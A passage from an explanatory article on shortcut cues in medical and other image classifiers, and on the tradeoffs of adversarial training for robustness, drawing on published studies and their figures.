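The network seems to recognise race fairly well even though it responds only to sex. In the actual Cedars-Sinai data, however, 58.5 percent of white patients and 54.1 percent of Black patients were men. With these proportions, the same calculation gives an AUC of only about 0.51, so the natural imbalance between the sexes can explain very little. Also, when Duffy and colleagues balanced the sexes in the Cedars-Sinai training data, the AUC for identifying white patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

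Differences in illness are a better explanation. A simple classifier given only the patients' recorded diagnoses distinguished white patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos. Signs of illness in the videos come from the heart rather than the ultrasound machine, but they would mislead a network at a hospital where the same illnesses were distributed differently.

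The finding does not directly apply to chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues' networks recognised race far more accurately than differences in diagnosis or body mass index could explain.

### Traces of the equipment

For X-rays, part of the explanation seems to be how hospitals take them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that view position is a major contributor to networks' ability to recognise race. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the X-rays enter through the back. Staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front with a portable machine. If patients of one race tend to arrive sicker, or go to a hospital that uses portable machines more often, view position will correlate with race.

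Lotter also found that weakening the influence of recording settings reduced underdiagnosis, in which a network misses disease more often in some groups than in others. This suggests that the settings affected diagnoses as well as predictions of race.

Sutariya and Petersen also mention a study by Burns and colleagues in which a network recognised race from an X-ray's histogram, which records only how many pixels have each grey level. A histogram contains no shapes, so the network could not have used the outline of the ribs or heart. But a patient's build and the machine's exposure setting can both change an X-ray's brightness, so the result does not show which of them supplied the cue.

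Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how networks trained by Hill and colleagues (2024) "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no knee X-ray should reveal. The researchers attributed these predictions to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one of these cues, the networks used another that they had not used before.

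The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American study that also supplied the images for the knee-pain network. If a network can use signs of the equipment to predict whether someone drinks beer, it might also use them to help predict how much pain patients report at a particular clinic. This is why the knee-pain researchers needed to test networks at recruitment sites that had supplied none of the training images. Because they ran that test, the beer finding does not refute their result.

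### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

The clearest evidence comes from pathology, where specialists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin, stains it with two dyes and scans the slide, and each of these steps varies between hospitals.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had sent each slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network that received only clinical information about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences in that information explain little of the result. Evening out the slides' colours lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85 on average. Some of the differences between hospitals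 are visible, such as the balance between the slides' two dyes, but differences in fine texture remained after colour correction.

A hospital's signature becomes a shortcut when its patients differ from those elsewhere. For example, the University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Networks that had trained on other slides from Chicago more often mistook its patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry, which is too few to measure the effect reliably.

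Researchers usually divide patients at random into training and test groups, which puts slides from the same hospital in both. Howard and colleagues compared this with a division that kept all of a hospital's slides in one group. Some AUCs fell to the level of guessing or below:

| Prediction | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, from breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
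| Ancestry, from squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry, from bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA, from head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucus-producing type of bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Of 56 features that the networks could predict with the hospitals mixed, 51 became harder to predict when the hospitals were kept separate, and 20 were no longer detectable. Predictability changed little for most features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, and for some that they cannot, including mutations in the gene TP53 in several cancers. Hidden cues therefore deserve more suspicion than visible ones, but some seem to come from the tumour.

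Keeping hospitals apart can also hide a real biological pattern that occurs at only one of them. Some of the mutations were also rare enough that chance could affect the scores. To test the effect of staining alone, Howard and colleagues took 69 slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining difference to 23 of them. A network identified the 23 perfectly. After the researchers tried to correct the colours, the AUC was still at least 0.934.

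Newer networks have the same problem. Pathology foundation models train on very large collections of slides and produce numerical summaries that other programs can use for many tasks. For each image, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes the 50 images with the most similar summaries and compares the influence of cancer type and hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that cancer type mattered more than hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the study covered ten models, and for all but one of them the hospital could be identified from the summaries with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

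*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later evaluation by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a scale where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Correcting both the colours and the summaries did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres in PathoROB, the benchmark used for such comparisons.

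Averages can hide the remaining failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared the influence of biology and hospital for individual images. Even in models where biology usually had more influence, the hospital had more for some images. Every model that summarised small patches of tissue had this weakness.

### Information a network encodes and information it uses

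A network encodes a trait if someone can recover the trait from its internal numbers, and uses the trait if its answers depend on it. In their test, Gichoya and colleagues froze a disease detector and trained a new final layer on it to predict race. To show that this test measures only encoding, Glocker and colleagues repeated it on networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. One had trained only on everyday photographs, and another had random weights and no training.

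| What the frozen network had learned | AUC for white patients | AUC for Asian patients | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A new layer predicted race as well when added to the network trained on photographs as when added to the disease detectors. Even a network with random weights preserved enough of the X-ray for a new layer to predict race better than chance. Successful prediction is therefore better evidence about the X-rays than about how a network makes its diagnoses. Only a failure to predict race would be informative about the diagnoses, because a network cannot use information that its final layer does not receive.

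To look for other evidence that disease detectors use race, Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helped with diagnosis, this network might have detected disease better, but its AUCs stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary disease detector's. The joint network predicted race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the frozen disease detectors did, so the ordinary detector encoded race much less strongly. This is evidence against the possibility that the two detected disease equally well because the ordinary detector was already using race.

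Disease appeared mostly in the second of the main directions in which the joint network's internal numbers varied, and race in the third and fourth. This suggests that the final layer could use one without the other, although weak connections would be hard to see.

Finally, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Among patients in one collection who had some finding, the network wrongly gave a clean result to 25 percent of Black patients and 19 percent of white patients before resampling, and to 21 and 20 percent after it. Most of the gap had come from differences between the groups in the test set.

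Another gap remained in the other collection, even after resampling. Among patients who had fluid around the lungs, the network detected it in 78 percent of white patients but only 72 percent of Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they did not rule it out. Mistakes in the original diagnoses could also produce such a gap, and resampling cannot correct those mistakes.

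MIT researchers found that the networks best at predicting patients' demographic traits also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups (MIT News, 2024). One would expect this if the networks used those traits as shortcuts. But the finding is a correlation across networks, and something else about their training could have increased both their ability to predict the traits and the differences in performance.

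There is better evidence in pathology that encoding a hospital's signature can cause errors. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* found that models that put more emphasis on biology lost less accuracy when researchers gave them a shortcut to exploit. Still, tests that scan the same slide on several machines have shown that a model can encode a great deal about a slide's origin while most of its diagnoses stay the same.

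### Telling photographs from generated images

The same problem arises outside medicine, in detecting AI-generated images. Here the label depends on whether a generator made the picture, so a detector should pick up faint traces of the generator. But the real and generated pictures in a training set may also differ in ways unrelated to the generator.

People are not very good at telling AI-generated images from real ones. In Roca and colleagues' *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), more than 12,500 players of an online quiz made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62 percent of the time. They did best with portraits and had particular trouble with landscapes. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, reported that a detector their team was developing was right more than 95 percent of the time on both real and generated images.

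Detectors can do far worse on unfamiliar pictures. In *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), Yan and colleagues collected generated images that people find hard to recognise as generated and tested nine existing detectors on them. Almost all the detectors classified the images as real. A detector's accuracy on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, especially as new generators appear.

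One trace that detectors find comes from the way many generators enlarge pictures. A generator may first work on a small grid of numbers and then expand it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, turn a grid of 64 by 64 positions into an image of 512 by 512 pixels by doubling its width and height three times. The simplest way to double a row of values is to repeat each one:

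100, 104, 102 → 100, 100, 104, 104, 102, 102

The differences between neighbours are now 0, 4, 0, −2 and 0. Every other difference is zero, which would be very unlikely in a photograph, where noise affects each pixel. Later steps in the generator smooth out this pattern, but a pixel's value can still depend slightly on its position in the grid. The effect on any one pixel may be far too small to see, but a detector can add it up over the whole picture, as with other weak cues. The Fourier transform shows a regular repetition as a set of narrow peaks.

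JPEG compression also leaves a regular pattern. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each one separately, which can create slight jumps where the blocks meet. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels can therefore come from either JPEG compression or a generator that enlarges by a factor of eight.

Many training sets combine photographs saved as JPEGs with generated images saved in a format that loses no detail. Suppose a detector learns only to label JPEGs "real" and everything else "generated". It will be 100 percent accurate on test images from the same collection. On a website that converts every upload to JPEG, it will label every image "real", so if half the uploads are generated, its accuracy will be 50 percent.

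Image size can have a similar effect. Generators usually produce pictures in a few fixed sizes, while photographs from the web come in many. Resizing them all to fit a network leaves different traces in each group.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on GenImage, a popular dataset of real and generated pictures, learned from differences in JPEG compression and image size between the two groups. After the researchers removed these differences from the training data, the detectors handled compressed images much better. Two of them also became more than 11 percentage points more accurate on images from generators they had not been trained on. Using these differences had made the detectors look reliable on familiar data, but they had learned less about the generators themselves.

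Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, removed more of the unwanted differences. They converted real photographs into the small grid that a generator works with, then expanded them again. Each copy had the same subject, size and shape as its original, so a detector had to tell them apart mainly by traces of the expansion. Their detectors depended less on irrelevant differences. But a detector trained this way learns about one stage of one family of generators, and a generator that works differently may leave no such trace.

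### Tests of a cue's origin

Pairs like these are the most exact form of matching. Patients can't be copied, so medical researchers compare groups with similar ages, diagnoses or other recorded traits. If a network's accuracy falls to chance after matching, the matched traits probably explain its earlier success. If its accuracy stays above chance, those traits don't fully explain it, but an unrecorded trait still could. Duffy and colleagues matched patients by sex, but the groups still differed in illness. Matching also excludes some patients, and a network may do worse just because it has fewer examples to learn from.

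Testing a network at new hospitals can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to record. If accuracy falls, however, the cause may be unclear, since a new hospital may have different patients as well as different machines. Steady accuracy does not prove that the cue comes from the patient either, because the same shortcut can be present at the new hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives this warning after examining networks whose training images of infected and uninfected patients often came from separate collections. For instance, if every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a network that recognises those machines will seem to recognise severe illness everywhere.

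Recording the same subject again avoids differences between patients. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same slides on three machines and compared the cancer grades that each network assigned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, average agreement between scanners was 0.956 for a network built for the task, 0.929 for one based on the foundation model Virchow2, and 0.905 for one based on the foundation model UNI. Most slides received the same grade every time, and most disagreements were by one grade.

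Because the tissue was identical, any change in the grade must have come from the scanning. The laboratory had stained each slide before the first scan, so the test could not detect any effect of staining. It also cannot show that a stable cue is a sign of cancer, because anything already on the glass would appear in all three scans. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposes using matched recordings in training to make foundation models less sensitive to stains and scanners.

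The most direct evidence that a network uses a cue comes from changing only that cue in the picture. In the experiment with the word "PNEUMONIA", the researchers used a program that searches for changes that would alter a network's answer. To change the answer from normal to abnormal, the program altered only the corner of the X-ray where the word would be. Removing the word from an abnormal X-ray changed the answer to normal. The results were this clear because the researchers had planted the cue themselves and it occupied one small area.

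A cue spread across the whole picture is harder to change by itself. Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce information about race in chest X-rays by cropping them to a rectangle around the lungs or by blacking out everything else. They trained disease detectors on the altered images and then used the frozen-network test:

| Images | AUC for race, same collection | AUC for race, another collection | AUC for disease, another collection |
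|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Outside of the lungs blacked out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping slightly reduced the information about race in the outside collection, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but had no such effect in the original one. These figures measure what the networks encoded, so we can't tell from them whether race ever influenced a diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups is more relevant to that question. With cropping, it fell from 0.078 to 0.068 in the outside collection but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in the original.

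Altering an image can also introduce a new cue. Blacking out part of an X-ray creates a sharp edge in the shape of the patient's lungs, which a network might learn to use. If a network trained on altered images remains accurate, the original network may still have relied on the altered cue, because Hill and colleagues found that blocking one cue can lead a network to learn another. Testing the original network on images with the cue altered is therefore more informative. If its answer changes, the network was using something that the alteration affected. Doctors still have to work out whether what it used is part of the disease.

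## What sensitivity costs, and what removing it costs

Even when a faint pattern is a real sign of disease, a network that depends on it can fail if the image changes slightly. Training can make networks less sensitive to such changes, but this usually also makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often images change and whether anyone is trying to fool the network.

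### Three kinds of reliability

A network can be reliable on familiar data, under ordinary changes, or against an adversary. In-distribution accuracy measures reliability on familiar data, and robust accuracy measures it against an adversary. Ordinary changes, such as different lighting, blur or heavier compression, are not intended to cause mistakes.

The model with one strong cue and 3,072 weak ones shows how far these can differ. Suppose again that the weak cues are pixels, each on average one grey level lighter in one category than in the other, and that a classifier uses their average. If a new lamp makes every picture one level lighter, the classifier will get almost all of the lighter category right and almost all of the darker category wrong. An adversary can do worse by lightening only the dark pictures and darkening only the light ones:

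| Cue used | Familiar pictures | Every picture one level lighter | One level against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3,072 weak cues | 99.7% | 50% | 0.3% |
| The strong cue | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who tested only on familiar pictures would choose the weak cues. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice in their mathematical model, but we have to test whether the same is true for real photographs.

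### Answers that change between near-identical images

Networks can change their answers even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Moving or resizing a photograph by a single pixel, a change people could not see, changed the top answer up to about 30 percent of the time.

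The highest figures came from an unusual setup where a small copy of the photograph sat on a larger background. When Azulay and Weiss cropped photographs as is normal in training and then moved the crop by one pixel, the network's answer changed 5 to 14 percent of the time. That is still a high rate, given that they applied the same small shift to every picture instead of searching for a harmful one.

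The main cause is that these networks discard positions as they process an image. Suppose a layer produces the readings 0, 0, 9, 0, where the 9 marks the tip of a dog's ear, and the next layer keeps only the first and third, 0 and 9. If the dog moves one pixel to the right, the readings become 0, 0, 0, 9, and the next layer keeps 0 and 0, so the ear disappears. One of the networks had reduced the number of positions by a factor of 60 in each direction by its last layers, so only one shift in 3,600 was certain to leave its answer the same.

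Blurring a layer's outputs before discarding some of them makes a network less sensitive to small shifts in a picture, because a feature such as an ear then leaves a trace in neighbouring positions. Training on shifted copies of pictures also helps, but mainly with pictures that resemble the training set. Azulay and Weiss found that both methods only partly solve the problem.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) looked for similar failures in video. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Four people removed any frames that looked noticeably different from the chosen one. The researchers then measured how often a network labelled the chosen frame correctly, and how often it labelled every similar frame correctly.

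Across 45 networks, the median difference between the two measures was 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. Even the best network fell from 84.8 to 70.2 percent on the harder collection. The stricter measure counts a single mistake in about 20 frames as a failure. An earlier study that Shankar and colleagues cite found that the best networks lost only about 3 points on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The stricter measure may be more relevant for a program that acts on every frame, such as one that steers a car.

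Training against deliberate attacks did little to prevent these mistakes. On the easier collection, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 53.6 to 43.2 percent, while a standard network's fell from 57.0 to 43.8 percent. The adversarially trained network's drop was about 3 points smaller than that of other networks with similar accuracy on the chosen frames, but both its scores were still lower than the standard network's. Training on images with noise, blur or compression did not reduce the drop.

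These experiments used networks from 2019 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to current networks. In more recent work on medical images, adversarial training helped much more with ordinary change.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training sets up a contest between two searches. One looks for the perturbation that raises a network's loss the most, and the other looks for weights that keep the loss low anyway:

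minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, f is the network, x is a training image with the label y, and L is the loss. The maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. Nobody can check them all, so the training program approximates the worst one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a common version for CIFAR-10:

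1. Take a group of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds the budget of 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
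6. Start again with another group of images.

Ten moves of 2/255 could add up to 20/255, well over the budget, so the search has room to change direction. The program has to search again each time an image comes up in training, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

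Many researchers now balance accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack, using a loss called TRADES:

loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. KL measures how much the perturbation changes the network's probabilities, and β sets the weight of the KL term. A typical value of β is 5.

Suppose one network gives a cat photograph a 90 percent probability of being a cat, and the perturbation lowers this to 30 percent. A second network's probability falls from 70 percent to 60. If the only other label is "dog", the first network's loss is about 4.1 and the second's about 0.5, so training favours the second network even though it is less sure of the right answer on the ordinary photograph. Real networks follow the same pattern. Salvatore and colleagues report that when robust networks classify CIFAR-10 images correctly, they typically give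 the correct label a probability of 60 to 70 percent, while standard networks often give it at least 95 percent.

Increasing β does not always improve robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 in a network built on self-attention. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2 to 93.1 percent, and robust accuracy fell from 71.2 to 70.7 percent.

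More training images improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. When Wu and colleagues used only CIFAR-10's own images, a network scored 77.2 percent on ordinary images and 56.9 percent under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator, the scores were 94.4 and 73.8 percent. So part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is due to a shortage of data. Networks with self-attention need especially large amounts of data, though, so other designs may gain less.

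### The best robust accuracy so far

Robust accuracy has risen a long way from zero. The table shows it on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The older figures come from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist attacks.

| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
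| Best in the ranking, October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last network has the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which covers networks published up to 2024, so newer ones may do better. *MeanSparse* (2024) started with an adversarially trained network and removed small variations of its internal features around their average values, which left attackers fewer slight changes to add together.

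Even this network's accuracy is 18 percentage points lower under attack. The gap is wider when there are more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, Wu and colleagues' network scored 82.5 percent on ordinary images and 44.1 percent under attack.

The score also depends on the attack. The MeanSparse network was right 78.2 percent of the time under a 50-step attack, about three points more than under AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended networks and found that many of the original results were more than 10 points too high.

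Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how a network handles changes outside the budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that shifts a picture's colours without changing its brightness and can reduce a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 percent.

Bunzel compared each robust network's accuracy on unattacked images with the published accuracy of a standard network. Among pairs with exactly the same design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Of the 184 robust networks he could match at least approximately, only two were more accurate than their standard versions, each by less than half a point.

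These averages include many older networks. Bunzel also looked up the standard results instead of training each pair in the same way, so other differences in training may have affected the gaps. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best standard network of any design, which scores 99.5 percent. The robust network therefore misclassifies 64 of every 1,000 ordinary images, compared with 5 for the standard one.

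Robustness has been hard to achieve in larger systems too. An altered photograph of a panda misled GPT-5 and other recent models that accept both pictures and text. Agents are programs that use such models to carry out tasks. *Auto-ART* cites work in which perturbed images caused agents to make systematic errors in matching words to the right parts of a picture and in using tools. An agent that misreads a picture can therefore take the wrong action.

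Making a network larger does not reliably reduce this sensitivity either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger networks generally have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, but that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

### Altered images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the results:

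loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the one in the TRADES loss.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, however large the network and the dataset become. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The prediction is a long extrapolation from networks that scored in the low seventies or below, and a new training method could change it.

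To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the altered images and then the originals, and scored about 25 points lower on the altered ones. If people labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

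The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their original labels. An image counted as valid if one person confidently gave the original label, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave it. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The remaining invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

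Like Gaziv and colleagues' photographs, this suggests that a small perturbation may change the correct label. When it does, a network should change its answer, but the standard test counts that as a mistake.

However, invalid images do not explain why networks lag behind people. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 percent, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

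The human figures are rough, because all three raters belonged to the research team. The 90.5 percent score also doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them, because this attack was designed to fool the network. A search for pictures that fool a particular person could produce a much lower score.

Some mathematical results suggest that no classifier can be perfectly robust. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin illustrate this in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* with points scattered evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, where the northern half is one category and the southern half is the other. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above or below the equator averages 1/n. With 3,072 dimensions, the typical height is about 0.018, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Almost every point is therefore so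 close to the boundary that a tiny change can move it into the other category, even if the classifier is perfect.

In this example the small change alters the correct label, so it is not what people usually mean by fooling a network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images. The geometric result is a warning, but it does not show that image classifiers must fail.

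Bastounis and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, but experiments suggest that attackers still have the advantage.

### Robust training on medical images

Medical images show more clearly what a network gains and loses when it gives up fragile patterns. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images for testing classifiers. The images were tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound scans (BreastMNIST). All results are balanced accuracy, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

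The researchers first tested whether fragile patterns alone could predict the labels, by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' random-target experiment with a perturbation budget of 4/255. New networks trained on the altered images, each with a wrong label, did much better than guessing on all five sets of ordinary test images. They scored 59.24 percent on PathMNIST, where guessing among nine kinds of tissue would give 11 percent, and 81.62 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50 percent.

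Mouton and colleagues conclude that the networks must have used non-robust features alone. This conclusion is too strong for PathMNIST, because perturbations with random targets can also add faint traces of visible features, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10. The PneumoniaMNIST result is harder to explain that way. The dataset has only two categories, so giving every image a wrong label reverses all the labels. A network that learned the visible signs of pneumonia would have associated them with the healthy label and scored below 50 percent.

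Next, the researchers used adversarial training to discourage networks from using fragile patterns. They used the TRADES loss with β set to 5 and a budget of 4/255. The resulting networks were much harder to fool:

| Collection | Robust network, ordinary images | Robust network, under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7% | 67.9% | 5.8 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7% | 73.9% | 9.8 |
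| BreastMNIST | 74.8% | 64.8% | 10.0 |
| OctMNIST | 72.6% | 59.0% | 13.6 |
| PathMNIST | 76.1% | 57.5% | 18.6 |

The standard networks scored almost zero under the same attacks, but they were better on ordinary images in every collection, by 2 to 12 percentage points.

Finally, Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with ordinary kinds of damage, including blur, noise, changed contrast and JPEG compression, and averaged the results. They give exact figures for two collections:

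| Collection and network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, robust | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, robust | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On corrupted images, the standard OctMNIST network's accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among its four categories, while the robust network kept most of its accuracy. Robust training improved accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 percentage points in four of the five collections. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where even the network trained on fragile patterns alone did well on corrupted images. So a pattern that an attacker can reverse may still remain useful in blurred or noisy images.

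Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' loss of accuracy to their reliance on non-robust features. The networks trained only on those features lost accuracy in much the same way, which supports this explanation. But adversarial training also exposes a network to thousands of altered images, and the standard networks had no comparable training. Some of the benefit may come from that exposure instead of from giving up non-robust features. Training another set of standard networks on blurred and noisy images would help separate the two explanations.

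### How much corruption makes robust training worthwhile

These figures are enough to work out when each network is the better choice. Suppose a share c of the images a clinic receives are corrupted. Robust training costs L points on each ordinary image and gains G points on each corrupted one, so the two networks do equally well when

(1 − c) · L = c · G, or c = L / (L + G)

For PathMNIST, L is 88.55 − 76.08 = 12.47 and G is 45.78 − 24.89 = 20.89. The break-even share is 12.47 / 33.36, or about 37 percent. For OctMNIST, L is 10.30 and G is 33.18, which gives about 24 percent. The table shows average accuracy on either side of those points:

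| Share corrupted | PathMNIST, standard | PathMNIST, robust | OctMNIST, standard | OctMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| 25% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 56.7% | 60.9% | 55.3% | 66.8% |
| 100% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A clinic with well-maintained equipment would probably have far fewer corrupted images than this, so the standard network would be the better choice on average. A service that collects photographs from many phones or old machines might have enough corrupted images to make robust training the better choice. The break-even point is lower for deliberate attacks because the standard network gets none of the attacked images right. If no images were corrupted, robust training would be better once attacks affected about 18 percent of PathMNIST images or 15 percent of OctMNIST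 images.

The break-even points depend heavily on what robust training is compared with. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network to handle the corruptions in the test. If such training raised the standard PathMNIST network's accuracy on corrupted images from 24.89 to 40 percent without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones, the break-even share of corrupted images would rise from 37 to 68 percent. If it raised accuracy on corrupted images above the robust network's 45.78 percent, robust training would be the less accurate choice whatever the share.

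A clinic could also use both networks. Blur and heavy compression are often easy to detect, so a program could send damaged images to the robust network and the rest to the standard one. If a quarter of the images were corrupted and the check made no mistakes, average accuracy on PathMNIST would be 77.9 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the standard network alone and 68.5 percent for the robust one. But an attacker could try to get past the check. Combining networks has also worked against attacks on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. The one that came closest to the best standard accuracy combined a robust classifier with a non-robust one and was 4.3 points below it.

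A network can do better than another on average and still not be good enough to use. The robust PathMNIST network classifies only 45.78 percent of the corrupted slides correctly. Taking a new picture would usually be better than trusting either network.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious. In OctMNIST, confusing two eye diseases counts the same as calling a diseased eye healthy. A clinic might prefer a network that misses fewer diseased eyes, even if its accuracy is lower, but balanced accuracy does not show which network that is.

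It is also unclear how well the figures apply to real hospitals. Mouton and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail in a tissue slide or a scan. They used one convolutional design and artificial corruptions, whereas a real change of hospital can alter the patients, the staining and the scanner together. Robust training may not help with all of these changes. Adversarial training also would not stop a network from relying on a visible shortcut, such as a printed word on an X-ray.

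### Large changes that networks miss

A network can also fail by giving the same answer after a picture has obviously changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could change what almost any image depicted without changing the activations inside a network, so its answer stayed the same.

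The same classifier can have both faults. The texture classifier described earlier reverses its answer after changes of one grey level, which nobody would see, but keeps its answer when an entire dark picture becomes 100 levels lighter.

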